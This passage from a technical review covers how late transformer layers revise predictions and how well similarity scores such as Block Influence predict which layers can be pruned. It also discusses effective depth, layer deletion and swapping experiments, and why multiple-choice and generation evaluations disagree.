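Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J's gain is clearly larger than the uncertainty. But the effect also appears in Llama 2 7B, where the readout after layer 19 beat the full model on all 14 datasets.

Attention causes most of the loss of accuracy in GPT-J. Removing only the late attention heads raised accuracy with wrong examples to 47.6%, while removing only the late feed-forward sublayers left it at 38.0%. The late feed-forward sublayers still ran in the first case, so the gain doesn't come merely from using a lens to decode an unfinished state.

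Halawi and colleagues then looked for attention heads that attend to and copy the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new item. They chose five such heads using a toy task. Zeroing these heads closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and incorrect labels on the 14 real datasets, and reduced accuracy little when the labels were correct. Zeroing five random heads had little effect. On the toy task, the five chosen heads raised the score of the false label by 6.5 points more than that of the true one.

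Whether the late layers make a mistake here depends on what the model should do. If the prompt consistently calls positive reviews "negative", continuing that pattern is a reasonable reading of the task. The late heads replace an answer based on the labels' usual meaning with one based on the examples. This revises the earlier prediction, but improves it only if the examples are right.

Zhou and colleagues found a less ambiguous case, using prompts in which "not" has only one sensible reading. From a chosen layer onwards, they let the final position attend only to itself and the first token, so it could no longer collect information from the rest of the prompt. Accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral-7B. They picked the best layer for each model on the same prompts, which inflates the gains somewhat but probably doesn't account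 for all of them.

In Llama-3.1-8B, attention around layer 14 of 32 helped the model process the negation, while attention around layer 17 promoted words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" after "not an amphibian". Blocking attention in much later layers made little difference. So attention just past the middle of the network can override a right answer on the kind of task where Deng reports that late layers rescue a wrong one.

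### Selecting cases by their outcome

Some newer reports of late layers overriding right answers are harder to interpret. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked models how often a letter occurs in a word. At most layers, a linear classifier could recover the right count from the state at the end of the word with over 80% accuracy. The accuracy of the models' own answers was close to the 33% expected from guessing.

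In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer's attention and feed-forward sublayers widened the probability gap between the model's answer and the correct count by about 9 and 8 percentage points, respectively. But Datta and colleagues measured this on about 100 prompts that the model had answered incorrectly, so the gap had to favour the wrong answer by the end. If every number had almost no probability in earlier layers, the gap had to grow later, whether or not the model had ever favoured the correct count. The model also answers "1" to nearly everything, so the same layer would probably help whenever the correct count is 1.

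A similar problem affects *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), which tested a model that answers questions about images. In 144 cases that the model got wrong, layers 20 to 28 lowered the probability of the right answer from 25% to 10%. In 56 cases that it got right, they raised it from 25% to 73%. With four options, 25% means no preference, so these layers formed a preference rather than reversing one. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found that the outcome was also decided late when prompts forbade a particular word. The forbidden word had almost no probability before layer 22 of 28, and the successes and failures separated only after that.

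Accuracy can also fall because of the answer's format. In the family stories that Curth and colleagues used, Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy on ten-step problems in the middle layers but only 10% at the end, where the top token was often a blank line of underscores. They suspect that the prompt format did not suit the model, so the late layers may have changed how the output would begin without revising the answer itself.

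### Late errors with early causes

Even a real late reversal may start earlier in the network. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, studied problems with many repeated steps, such as tracking a state through 50 actions. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made a mistake, both the right token and the wrong one rose from ranks beyond 10,000 into the top ten between about layers 20 and 26. The late heads that wrote the answer carried both tokens.

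The heads that determined the choice between them were much earlier. Zeroing any one of four heads, three in the first layer and one in the fourteenth, raised the average probability of the right token by about 60 percentage points on the errors studied. The effect also appeared on newly sampled errors, and predictions that were already right mostly stayed right. A researcher who looked only at the lens might attribute an error to the late layers when it began with a head in the first layer, and could make the same mistake about an apparent rescue.

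### From constructed pairs to ordinary text

Deng's pairs can isolate the effect of a single word, but they may not represent how models handle negation elsewhere. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built 105,048 pairs from six existing question sets, with negated questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Eight recent models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases when a question they had answered correctly was negated.

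When the models did change their answer, they seemed to do so more by preventing the original answer than by reversing it late. In Gemma 3 12B, information about the negation reached the final position about halfway through the network. Later heads then attended less to words such as "Spain" and so retrieved less support for "Madrid". One head's attention to such words fell from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated the original one. A model that works this way can produce "Paris" without first settling on "Madrid".

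Deng also tested 96 pairs of short natural-language scenarios with two answer options. When the models wrote answers freely, Qwen2.5-7B got only 69% of pairs right and Llama-3-8B only 54%. With the late layers removed, high-dip pairs flipped somewhat more often than low-dip ones (50% against 36%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The relationship was clearer when Deng compared the probabilities of the full wording of each option. In a second set of 96 scenarios, compressing Qwen's late layers flipped 46% of high-dip pairs and 8% of low-dip pairs, while the result in Llama was borderline. This suggests the dip has some predictive value beyond short constructed sentences, at least when the model chooses between fixed options. Free writing was harder to test because damaging Qwen's late layers either barely affected its answers or ruined nearly all of them. This leaves open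 whether the dip predicts which freely written answers will fail.

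## Scoring a layer by how little it changes its input

The direct way to measure a layer's contribution is to delete it and see how much worse the model performs, but this requires running the model on the same text once for every layer. Many researchers instead measure how similar each layer's output is to its input, which scores all the layers in one run, and treat a layer that barely changes its input as dispensable. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, timed both approaches when removing a quarter of the layers of Llama 3 8B. The process took 8.6 minutes on average with similarity scores and 4.6 hours with deletion tests.

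Similarity scores remain popular because they save computation. But a small change to the residual stream can determine which token the model ranks first, so showing that a layer barely changes its input doesn't show that the layer is unnecessary or that it leaves the prediction unchanged.

### Block Influence

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, introduced the best-known of these scores, Block Influence. If h(l) is the residual stream entering layer l and |h(l)| is its length, then

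BI(l) = 1 − average of [ h(l) · h(l+1) / ( |h(l)| × |h(l+1)| ) ].

A layer's score is one minus the cosine similarity between its input and output, averaged over all token positions in some sample text. A layer scores 0 if it leaves the direction of the residual stream unchanged, and 1 if it rotates it by 90 degrees.

Suppose the stream has only two entries. The unembedding ignores the first, and the model predicts the token Rome if the second is positive and Athens if it is negative.

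| Layer | Stream before | Layer adds | Stream after | Block Influence | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, −0.5) | (0, 1) | (10, 0.5) | 0.005 | Changes from Athens to Rome |
| B | (10, 0.5) | (−10, 0) | (0, 0.5) | 0.95 | Stays Rome |

For layer A, the cosine similarity is 99.75 / 100.25, or 0.995. Someone using Block Influence to choose a layer to remove would pick A, even though it is the only layer that affects the answer.

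The score relies on the fact that deleting a layer changes nothing if the layer's output equals its input. Men and colleagues extend this to layers whose output nearly equals their input, which works only if small changes have little effect on the rest of the network.

The score also ignores changes in the length of the stream vector. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PCC*, count this among its main weaknesses. A layer that doubled every entry of the stream would score 0. The doubling would have no immediate effect, because later sublayers and the unembedding normalise their input, but it would halve the weight of everything later layers add, relative to what is already in the stream.

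Despite these problems, the first results were impressive. Men and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring layers from four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, cutting about a quarter of the parameters, and the models kept 85% to 92% of their average score on 13 benchmarks. These percentages somewhat overstate how much ability the models kept, because the scores include correct guesses. On CMNLI, a test with three possible answers, the intact Llama 2 7B scored 33.0%, about what guessing would give, so removing layers could hardly lower its score.

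The average also hides large differences between tasks. Llama 2 7B's accuracy on MMLU fell only from 45.4% to 44.0%, but its score for writing news summaries fell from 19.4 to 0.67. In a quantised version of the same model, removing 27% of the layers left MMLU accuracy at 43% but raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8.

### Why deep layers score low

Deep layers tend to get low scores partly because the stream grows longer with depth, while normalisation keeps the vector that each sublayer adds at about the same length. Men and colleagues show that in an untrained model, the stream's length grows roughly with the square root of the number of layers.

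Suppose that every addition has length 1 and is at right angles to all earlier ones. After i additions the stream has length √i, and the next layer's input and output have

cosine similarity = √( i / (i + 1) ).

Block Influence is then 0.29 for the layer that follows the first addition, 0.024 after 20 additions and 0.012 after 40. Men and colleagues take such a decline as a sign that deep layers may matter less. But in this example every layer adds a vector of the same length, orthogonal to all earlier ones, and the unembedding receives their sum. The last vector contributes as much to that sum as the first, and its layer scores lower only because the residual stream has a larger norm by then.

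This makes fixed cut-offs misleading. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) labels layers "idle" if they are very similar to the neighbouring layer, as in layers 23 to 28 of one model, where the similarity exceeds 95%. In the example above, the similarity also exceeds 95% from the eleventh addition onwards, but no layer is idle.

Men and colleagues note that the last layer is an exception. It should be one of the least important layers according to the growth argument, but deleting it raised the perplexity of Llama 2 7B from 7.60 to 13.37. Deleting only its feed-forward sublayer raised perplexity to 12.35, while deleting only its attention sublayer raised it to 7.65. Men and colleagues suggest that the last feed-forward sublayer works as part of the unembedding.

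A single very large entry can also inflate similarity. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, but without the first entry it would be 0. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that one such entry accounts for much of the similarity between layers in LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in hidden tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the largest entry made little difference.

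### A tiny score on a decisive layer

Hinostroza and colleagues proved that no score is low enough to make deletion safe. For any labelled dataset without repeated inputs and any small positive number ε, there is a transformer that answers every item correctly but gets every item wrong when one particular layer is removed. That layer has a similarity score of ε, the lowest in the network. This score is calculated in the same way as Block Influence.

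The simplest version of the proof uses three layers and a stream with three entries. The first two entries are the scores of class 0 and class 1, and the final classifier ignores the third. The right answer is always class 0. The table shows this construction with specific numbers and omits normalisation.

| Step | Full model | Layer's score | Layer 2 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 1, 0) | | (0, 1, 0) |
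| Layer 1 adds 10 to the third entry | (0, 1, 10) | 0.90 | (0, 1, 10) |
| Layer 2 adds 1 to the first entry | (1, 1, 10) | 0.005 | (0, 1, 10) |
| Layer 3 adds ten times the first entry to itself and takes 10 from the third | (11, 1, 0) | 0.89 | (0, 1, 0) |

The full model chooses class 0 by a wide margin. Without layer 2, layer 3 has nothing to amplify in the first entry, so the model chooses class 1. Replacing 10 with 100 throughout lowers layer 2's score to 0.00005, and larger numbers lower it further.

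The general proof extends this to any number of classes. Layer 2 adds a weak signal for the right class. Layer 3 amplifies that signal and adds a weak one for a wrong class, so the wrong signal is stronger only if layer 2 is missing.

According to Hinostroza and colleagues, this failure requires later layers to amplify a small change and other layers to make large changes that don't affect the answer. Amplification isn't necessary, since layer A in the Rome example changed the top token without it. But it allows a tiny change to produce a confident answer instead of only reordering nearly tied tokens.

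The proof concerns hand-designed networks. It shows that a low score is no guarantee, but only measurements can show how often the score fails in trained models.

### How well the score predicts damage

Hinostroza and colleagues deleted layers one at a time from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and tested the models on ten datasets. They measured the damage as

relevance = 1 − (accuracy without the layer − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance),

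treating any accuracy below chance as equal to chance. A value of 0 means no damage, 1 means that the model is reduced to guessing, and a negative value means that it improves.

The correlation between the similarity score and the change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. The correlations are negative apparently because a loss of accuracy counts as a negative change, so removing layers with higher scores tended to reduce accuracy more. But the score accounts for only about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation, respectively. The comparison left out the first two and last two layers, which are easy to recognise as important, and including them would probably have strengthened the correlations.

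The score fails most clearly on OLMo's layer 16. The layer's similarity score is low, but deleting the layer reduced accuracy by 66% on average across the ten datasets. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the model did no better than guessing. Hinostroza and colleagues attribute this to later layers amplifying the layer's small change, but the deletion alone doesn't show how the damage arises.

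Hinostroza and colleagues also report that the score misplaced a layer in 93.8% of cases. This figure overstates the problem, because a layer counts as misplaced unless its position among the 28 is exactly right. A random ranking would misplace a layer 96.4% of the time, and where deleting any of several layers causes almost no damage, their true order is mostly noise. When they counted only substantial errors, the score still failed in 53.6% of cases.

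### Two conclusions that depend on the score

He et al. (2024) concluded that the same layers are unimportant whatever the task, because similarity scores were nearly identical across datasets. Hinostroza et al. reproduced that pattern, but their deletion tests showed that a layer's importance can depend on the task. Removing OLMo's layer 14 reduced its accuracy by about 41% on mathematics instructions and about 1% on programming instructions. Removing Mistral's layer 23 improved accuracy by about 25% on the mathematics set and reduced it by about 6% on the programming set.

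Accuracy is noisier than similarity, which exaggerates the contrast. But in tests of different sample sizes for Llama 3 8B, the results changed little beyond about 500 examples, so noise probably doesn't explain differences this large. A layer can rotate the residual stream by the same angle on every kind of text and still supply something that only some tasks need.

The other conclusion was that reasoning requires nearly all the layers. Gromov and colleagues removed contiguous groups of layers and found that accuracy held up at first on MMLU but fell immediately on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending to a passage. Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3 8B but chose each layer to remove by its effect on accuracy in the task's training data. Accuracy on HellaSwag stayed above 75% with 22% of the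 layers removed.

Part of this gain comes from removing layers one at a time and rescoring after each removal. Doing the same with similarity scores made the fall on HellaSwag less abrupt, though the overall pattern remained. On GSM8K, choosing layers by accuracy kept performance nearly intact for only about the first two removals. The result therefore overturns the conclusion much more clearly for choosing between endings than for solving math problems.

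Further evidence suggests that calculation needs more of the network. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) used Block Influence to choose a quarter of Llama 3.1 8B's layers to remove, then fine-tuned the pruned model on answers generated by the intact one. The pruned model recovered nearly 90% of its original accuracy on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4% of its performance on tasks that require writing an answer. Fine-tuning all the weights of a pruned Llama on GSM8K's training questions raised its GSM8K accuracy from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model. A better choice of layers might have reduced the loss.

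### Effective depth

Block Influence compares neighbouring layers. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) compare every pair of layers and combine the results into one number for the whole model. Other researchers use "effective depth" for measures they get by skipping layers, but this measure doesn't involve skipping any.

The comparison uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same set of passages. It runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotations of the stream. If r(k) is the average CKA between layers that are k apart in a model with L layers, then

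effective depth = L / ( 1 + 2 × sum over k from 1 to L − 1 of (1 − k/L) × r(k) ).

The effective depth equals L² divided by the sum of all entries in an L-by-L table of similarities between the states at different layers. If the states were unrelated, the diagonal entries would be 1 and the rest 0, so the effective depth would be L. If all the states were the same, every entry would be 1 and the effective depth would be 1.

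A 32-layer model with an effective depth of 1.5 might seem to waste nearly all its layers. To see why it need not, suppose again that every layer adds something equally large and unrelated to all the other additions. The stream after layer j then contains everything that was there after an earlier layer i, and the CKA between them is i/j. With three layers, the similarities are 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3. The table adds up to 6, and the effective depth is 9/6, or 1.5. For L layers, the table adds up to L(L + 1)/2, so

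reference value = L² / ( L(L + 1)/2 ) = 2L / (L + 1).

This is always below 2. For 32 layers it is 1.94, even though every layer does something entirely different. The states are similar because each one includes all the earlier additions.

Gahtan and colleagues measured 16 models on 10,000 passages of web text, and 15 of them fell 20% to 44% below this reference. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had an effective depth of 1.47. Models with random weights had values in the same low range, so most of the effect comes from the architecture rather than from training.

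The remaining gap is largely due to similarities between the layers' additions. Adjusting the reference for the sizes of the additions did not close the gap, but including their measured similarities more than closed it. These similarities don't necessarily mean that the layers are redundant, because CKA ignores sign. An addition that was the exact negative of an earlier one would count as perfectly similar to it. The cancellation between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues found could therefore look like redundancy under CKA.

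Gahtan and colleagues also tried to raise effective depth directly by training 12-layer models in which each sublayer shrank the stream before adding to it. Shrinking it to 75% barely changed the effective depth. Shrinking it to 50% or less raised the effective depth, but those models learned little more than how common each character was, so a higher effective depth is not always an improvement.

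### When the first token dominates

Effective depth is also sensitive to the first token. In many models, the stream vector at the first position becomes far longer than those at other positions, up to 310 times as long in Llama 3.1 8B. Gahtan and colleagues average the stream over all the tokens in a passage before comparing layers, so this one vector can dominate the average. When they used only the second position, Llama's gap below the reference grew from 24% to 41%.

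The same problem, rather than unusually distinct layers, explains why one model scored above the reference. Gemma-3-12B had an effective depth of 2.30, about 17% above its reference of 1.96. When the researchers rescaled every token's vector to the same length before averaging, it fell to 34% below the reference, and all the other models were below it too. The larger Gemma-3-27B showed the same reversal. The origin of this anomaly is unclear, since it didn't appear in an untrained Gemma model or in small versions that the researchers trained briefly.

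Block Influence is less vulnerable to this problem because it calculates a similarity for each token before averaging, so a first token that is 310 times as long still counts only once.

### Where similarity scores remain useful

*Skip-It?* (2025) separates geometric redundancy, where a layer's input and output are close together, from functional redundancy, where performance on a task doesn't depend on the layer. Similarity scores measure geometric redundancy directly. They are a poor substitute for measuring functional redundancy when the task is known, but they have an advantage when it isn't.

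In one test, Hinostroza and colleagues scored the layers of Llama 3 8B on 1,500 samples of general web text, removed a quarter of the model, and tested the result on eight benchmarks. The intact model averaged 70.0%. The version pruned by similarity averaged 59.7%, compared with 50.2% for their own accuracy-based method and 52.7% for a method that measures how each deletion affects perplexity. The accuracy-based method had kept the layers that were useful for predicting web text, which were often not the ones needed for the benchmarks.

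The ranking changed when the scoring data included examples from all eight benchmarks, with the accuracy-based method averaging 65.0% and similarity 60.1%. With training data from only one benchmark, the accuracy-based average ranged from 56.3% to 63.2%, while similarity stayed near 60% regardless of the data. Similarity is therefore a reasonable default for a general-purpose model, but deletion tests are better if representative tasks are available.

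Fine-tuning after removal makes the choice of selection method less important. With a quarter of the layers removed, fine-tuned models scored 60.5% with accuracy-based selection and 59.6% with similarity-based selection, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. With half of the layers removed, the scores were 42.2% and 31.2%.

Block Influence is also much better at ranking individual layers than effective depth is. When Gahtan and colleagues removed two layers from Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity rose from 4.6 to 5.8 if they chose the layers by Block Influence, and to 662 if they chose them by how much each layer's removal changed the effective depth.

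But *SimDiff* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that pruning by Block Influence can make performance collapse abruptly after a certain number of layers are removed. This happened in Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, while Llama 2 7B was fairly stable. With a quarter of its layers removed, Llama 2 7B kept 88.5% of its performance, which rose to 91.4% when the method also measured the length of the vector each layer adds to its input. A second version of the length measure gave only 88.7%, so ignoring length seems to be a minor problem in that model.

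Researchers who can run some deletion tests could use similarity to choose which layers to test first. Testing the low-scoring layers before removing them would expose a case like OLMo's layer 16. The shortlist would still miss dispensable layers with high scores, such as layer B in the Rome example, but keeping those layers only reduces the possible savings and doesn't damage the model.

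## Deleting one layer and choosing what to measure

Deleting a layer and rerunning the model directly measures the effect of removing that layer, which similarity scores such as Block Influence only estimate. Researchers run the intact model on some text and record its internal states and outputs, then run it again on the same text with layer s skipped and compare the two runs. The same layer can look essential or dispensable depending on which outcome they compare.

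| Outcome | What a small effect suggests | What the outcome can miss |
|---|---|---|
| What later layers add to the stream | Later layers don't depend on the deleted one | The deleted layer's direct contribution to the token scores |
| Next-token probabilities at the same position | The layer matters little for this prediction | Effects on other positions |
| Predictions at later positions in a fixed text | Later positions make little use of what the layer added | Effects that pass through the choice of token |
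| Perplexity | The model predicts real text about as well on average | A rare but decisive error |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | The right option still outranks the others | Whether the model would write any of the options |
| Accuracy of written answers | The model can still do the whole task | Whether a failure comes from reasoning, from formatting or from not stopping |

### Which computations depend on a layer

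Csordás and colleagues compared the first three outcomes in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, mostly on ten problems from GSM8K. They first took the intact model and divided the length of each layer's addition by the length of the stream it adds to. This ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the network, fell sharply around the middle (especially for attention), and rose again in the last few layers. The drop came at about the depth where layers switch from mostly erasing to mostly strengthening what is in the stream.

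They then skipped each layer in turn. If F(l) is what layer l adds in the intact run and F̄(l) is what it adds when an earlier layer s is missing, then

relative change at layer l = | F(l) − F̄(l) | / | F(l) |.

A value of 0 means layer l adds exactly what it did before, and a value of 1 means the change is as large as the original addition. For the output, they measured the distance between the two vectors of next-token probabilities. In both cases, they kept only the largest value over all positions and prompts.

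Skipping a layer in the first half often changed what later layers added, while skipping one in the second half changed it much less. Yet the second-half layers affected the next-token probabilities about as much as the earlier ones did. The two results are compatible because the residual stream is a sum. If no later layer reacts to the deletion, then

final stream without layer s = final stream − F(s).

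Suppose layer 60 adds 2 points to Rome's lead over Athens and no later layer uses that information. Deleting layer 60 then reduces Rome's final lead by 2 points, even though layers 61 to 80 add exactly what they did before.

Csordás and colleagues next tested whether a layer matters for later tokens. They chose a random position in the text, skipped the layer only up to that position, and measured changes only after it. Most layers in the second half now had almost no effect on later layers or on the predicted probabilities. The architecture explains some of this decline, because a layer can influence later positions only if attention in a higher layer reads its output. The last layer therefore can't influence them at all. But layer 45 still has 35 attention sublayers above it, so the drop near the middle must reflect something the model learned.

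They concluded that the second half of the network mainly refines the current prediction. As a check, they applied the logit lens and found that its predictions started to approach the final ones at about the same depth. The KL divergence fell, and the lens's top five tokens overlapped more with the model's. This refinement can replace tokens as well as sharpen the distribution, since a rising overlap means new tokens are entering the top five. However, the logit lens can't distinguish such changes from drift in the stream's format.

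Because the metric keeps only the largest change across the ten prompts, a small value means that no position changed much. This is good evidence that second-half layers rarely affect later tokens on school mathematics problems. A large value is weaker evidence because it can come from a single token, so the finding that late layers matter for the current output could rest on a few positions. School mathematics also may not represent other kinds of text.

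Csordás and colleagues also found that some layers build on particular earlier ones. They subtracted what one layer had added from the input of a later layer, without letting the change spread further. Most pairs of layers barely interacted, but a few, sometimes far apart, interacted strongly. Some of these links across positions resembled induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.

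*From Words to Amino Acids* repeats the skip test on seven families of protein models. Some of these fill in hidden amino acids and have no "future" tokens, so the researchers skipped a layer at some positions and measured the effect at others. Late layers again had little effect on the remaining computation in most families. The exception was ESM3, where the weakest effects were mainly in the earliest layers. Qwen3 32B also differed from the other language models that Csordás and colleagues tested, because its layers hardly built on one another across positions until around layer 40.

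### Harder problems and deeper models

A layer can use only what earlier layers have produced, so a model that solves a problem in several steps within one pass has to perform the later steps in later layers. To look for this, Csordás and colleagues computed the average depth of the layers that influence later positions. If e(l) is the size of layer l's influence, then

depth score = sum of l × e(l) / sum of e(l).

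They used 20 competition mathematics problems at each difficulty level, and 20 questions that chain several facts together for each number of steps. The depth score didn't rise with difficulty or with the number of steps.

They also replaced the residual stream at a single token and layer with an average state, to find the depth at which the model no longer needed that token. When Llama 3.1 8B solved an arithmetic problem, every token mattered until about the middle of the network. If the model had worked through the expression in order, it should have needed the numbers for later steps until deeper layers. The result for a two-step factual question was less clear.

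These results make it unlikely that models use a large block of otherwise idle layers for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues also take them as evidence that models don't break problems into steps within a single pass, which is too strong as a general claim. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped an intermediate concept such as "Mars" for another, the final answer often changed to match, which is hard to explain unless the model uses intermediate steps. A depth score averages over the whole network, and with 20 examples per level it could easily miss a shift of a few layers.

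Csordás and colleagues trained models from scratch on arithmetic, and these models used more layers for later steps. But fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of problem had only a marginal effect, mostly on the last one or two tokens before the answer.

They also tested whether a deeper model performs computations that a shallower one lacks. They trained a linear map from each layer of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B to each layer of the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so they concluded that the larger model spreads the same computation over more, smaller steps. But the best match isn't necessarily a close one, and any new computation would be in the part that the maps failed to predict. The experiment also covers only one pair of models. Across 132 other models, deeper ones scored higher on benchmarks even after accounting for width, so the additional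 layers seem useful.

In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) extended the study to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including base models and models trained to follow instructions or write long chains of reasoning. At every size, skipping layers in the second half of the network had weaker effects than skipping earlier ones. They found no clear sign that models used more of the network when they were trained for reasoning or given harder tasks.

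To compare models, Hu and colleagues located the start of late refinement in three ways, none of which involves deletion. They used the point where layers switch from erasing to strengthening, the point where the logit lens's KL divergence from the final output falls below half its maximum, and the point where the overlap in the top five tokens first exceeds 30%. For Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, these points were 73%, 91% and 94% of the way through the network, so the share of layers that only refine the prediction ranges from about a quarter to about a sixteenth, depending on the definition. The KL criterion is also unstable. In the smallest reasoning model, it put the transition at 7% on GSM8K but at 75% and 89% on the other two tasks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this instability. Their finding that the proportion is roughly constant is better supported than any particular value for it.

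### Deleting and swapping neighbouring layers

Lad and colleagues measured how often a model's top-ranked token stays the same after an intervention, which is closer to everyday use. In four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, they deleted each layer in turn and, separately, swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions. This range evidently excludes the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model and left the predictions spread over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers was similarly harmful in some models, though GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions.

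In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. To see what this implies, write A(h) and B(h) for what two neighbouring layers add to a stream h:

normal order: h + A(h) + B(h + A(h))

swapped: h + B(h) + A(h + B(h))

A deleted: h + B(h).

If neither layer's addition depends on the other's, both orders give h + A(h) + B(h). Swapping the layers then leaves the output unchanged, while deleting A removes its contribution. The results therefore suggest that neighbouring middle layers are fairly independent and that each contributes something. They are also evidence against middle layers being redundant copies of one another, since deleting a redundant copy would not hurt performance.

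This independence may not hold in newer models. GPT-2 doesn't show the cancellation between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues found in Llama 3 and four other families. If a layer in those models cancels the previous layer's update in response to it, reversing their order should do more damage than it does in GPT-2.

### Four proposed stages

The difference between the ends and the middle of the network led Lad and colleagues to propose four stages. They supported the proposal with measurements on models from five families, including Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5.

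| Stage | Proposed job | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join fragments into words and names | Early heads attend mostly to nearby tokens, and one head in Pythia 2.8B gathers the fragments of long words |
| Feature engineering | Work out meaning from context | A linear classifier can best tell the senses of a word such as "bank" apart in the middle layers, where the logit lens still gives very uncertain predictions |
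| Prediction ensembling | Turn these features into likely next tokens | Feed-forward units that promote specific tokens become common from about the midpoint and peak at about 85% depth |
| Residual sharpening | Remove irrelevant content and narrow the prediction | Units that suppress specific tokens outnumber the promoting ones in the last layers |

The evidence for "ensembling" includes a test of whether the next token would end in "-ing". Classifiers that combined several promoting units did better than those using a single unit, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction. This shows that the units hold complementary information, but not that the model combines it the way the classifiers do.

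The labels "promoting" and "suppressing" come from each unit's fixed output weights, so they may give an inaccurate measure of suppression in newer models, where coefficients can be negative.

To test the last stage, Lad and colleagues ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating layers in the second half of the model concentrated the final predictions more than repeating earlier layers did. More concentrated predictions aren't necessarily more accurate, but benchmark scores also improved when the repeated layers were 80% to 90% of the way through. This is fairly good evidence that late layers sharpen the distribution. They could do so without rejecting a wrong answer, since strengthening a correct leading token would also sharpen it.

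### Refinement, redundancy or averaging

A model may still work after a layer is deleted because that layer made only a small refinement, because other layers hold the same information, or because later layers compensate through self-repair. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) adds the possibility that many layers make similar but noisy estimates, and adding them up averages out the noise.

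Liu and colleagues compared this averaging account with two others. In one, each layer builds new concepts from those of the layer before. In the other, the layers refine the stream along a smooth path. In Pythia-410M, the middle layers turned the stream by similar small angles for 99.6% of tokens. The other 0.4%, mostly the first tokens of documents, stopped changing early. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer turned the stream by less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. They take this as evidence against the account in which layers build new concepts, which predicts that extra layers would add new kinds of processing. The directions of additions from one layer to the next were also only weakly related, whereas the smooth-path account predicts that they should be similar.

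If L layers make estimates whose errors are independent, each with variance v, then

variance of the average error = v / L.

Liu and colleagues fitted the training results of about 200 models and found that the depth-dependent part of the loss was inversely proportional to depth raised to the power 1.2 ± 0.3, consistent with this formula. But in their small-network experiments, smooth refinement produced the same scaling when training was incomplete, so the exponent can't settle the question. The damage from deleting OLMo's layer 16 shows that small angles are also weak evidence that layers do similar jobs.

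The averaging account shows why robustness to single deletions doesn't mean that layers are wasted. In an ideal average of 32 layers, losing one raises the error variance by about 3%, but losing 16 doubles it. Refinement, redundancy and averaging would all produce much the same robustness to a single deletion, so we can't use it to tell which of them is correct.

### Scoring options and writing answers

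Many claims that layers are dispensable come from multiple-choice tests. The evaluator counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice, so the model never has to write an answer. In a generation test, the model writes a response one token at a time, and the evaluator checks its final answer.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, deleted single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU with both methods. With option scoring, only the earliest layers seemed important. When the models had to write their answers, deleting middle and late layers also lowered scores substantially.

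Song and colleagues conclude that generation reveals the role of these layers in reasoning. But both methods used the same questions, so the extra failures might instead occur because the model writes its answer in a form the evaluator can't read. On GSM8K, deleting any one of a few layers of Qwen3-8B, including the last, lowered accuracy by as much as 50 percentage points or more. The last layer feeds directly into the unembedding, so the drop from deleting it could reflect damage to the output rather than to reasoning.

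The gap between the two kinds of test is even larger when researchers remove more of the model. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed either eight attention sublayers or eight feed-forward sublayers from Mistral-7B-Instruct. The table shows the scores in percent.

| Test | Intact | Without eight attention sublayers | Without eight feed-forward sublayers |
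|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, options scored | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.1 |
| Average of five multiple-choice tests | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| GSM8K, written answers | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| Average of five generation tests | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |

The gap arises partly because option scoring ignores nearly all of the vocabulary. He et al. found that the option letters were usually not among the most probable next tokens. Suppose an intact model gives "The" 60%, "B" 2% and "A" 1%, and a damaged one gives a meaningless symbol 60%, "B" 0.2% and "A" 0.1%. Option scoring picks B both times, although the damaged model would most likely write the symbol.

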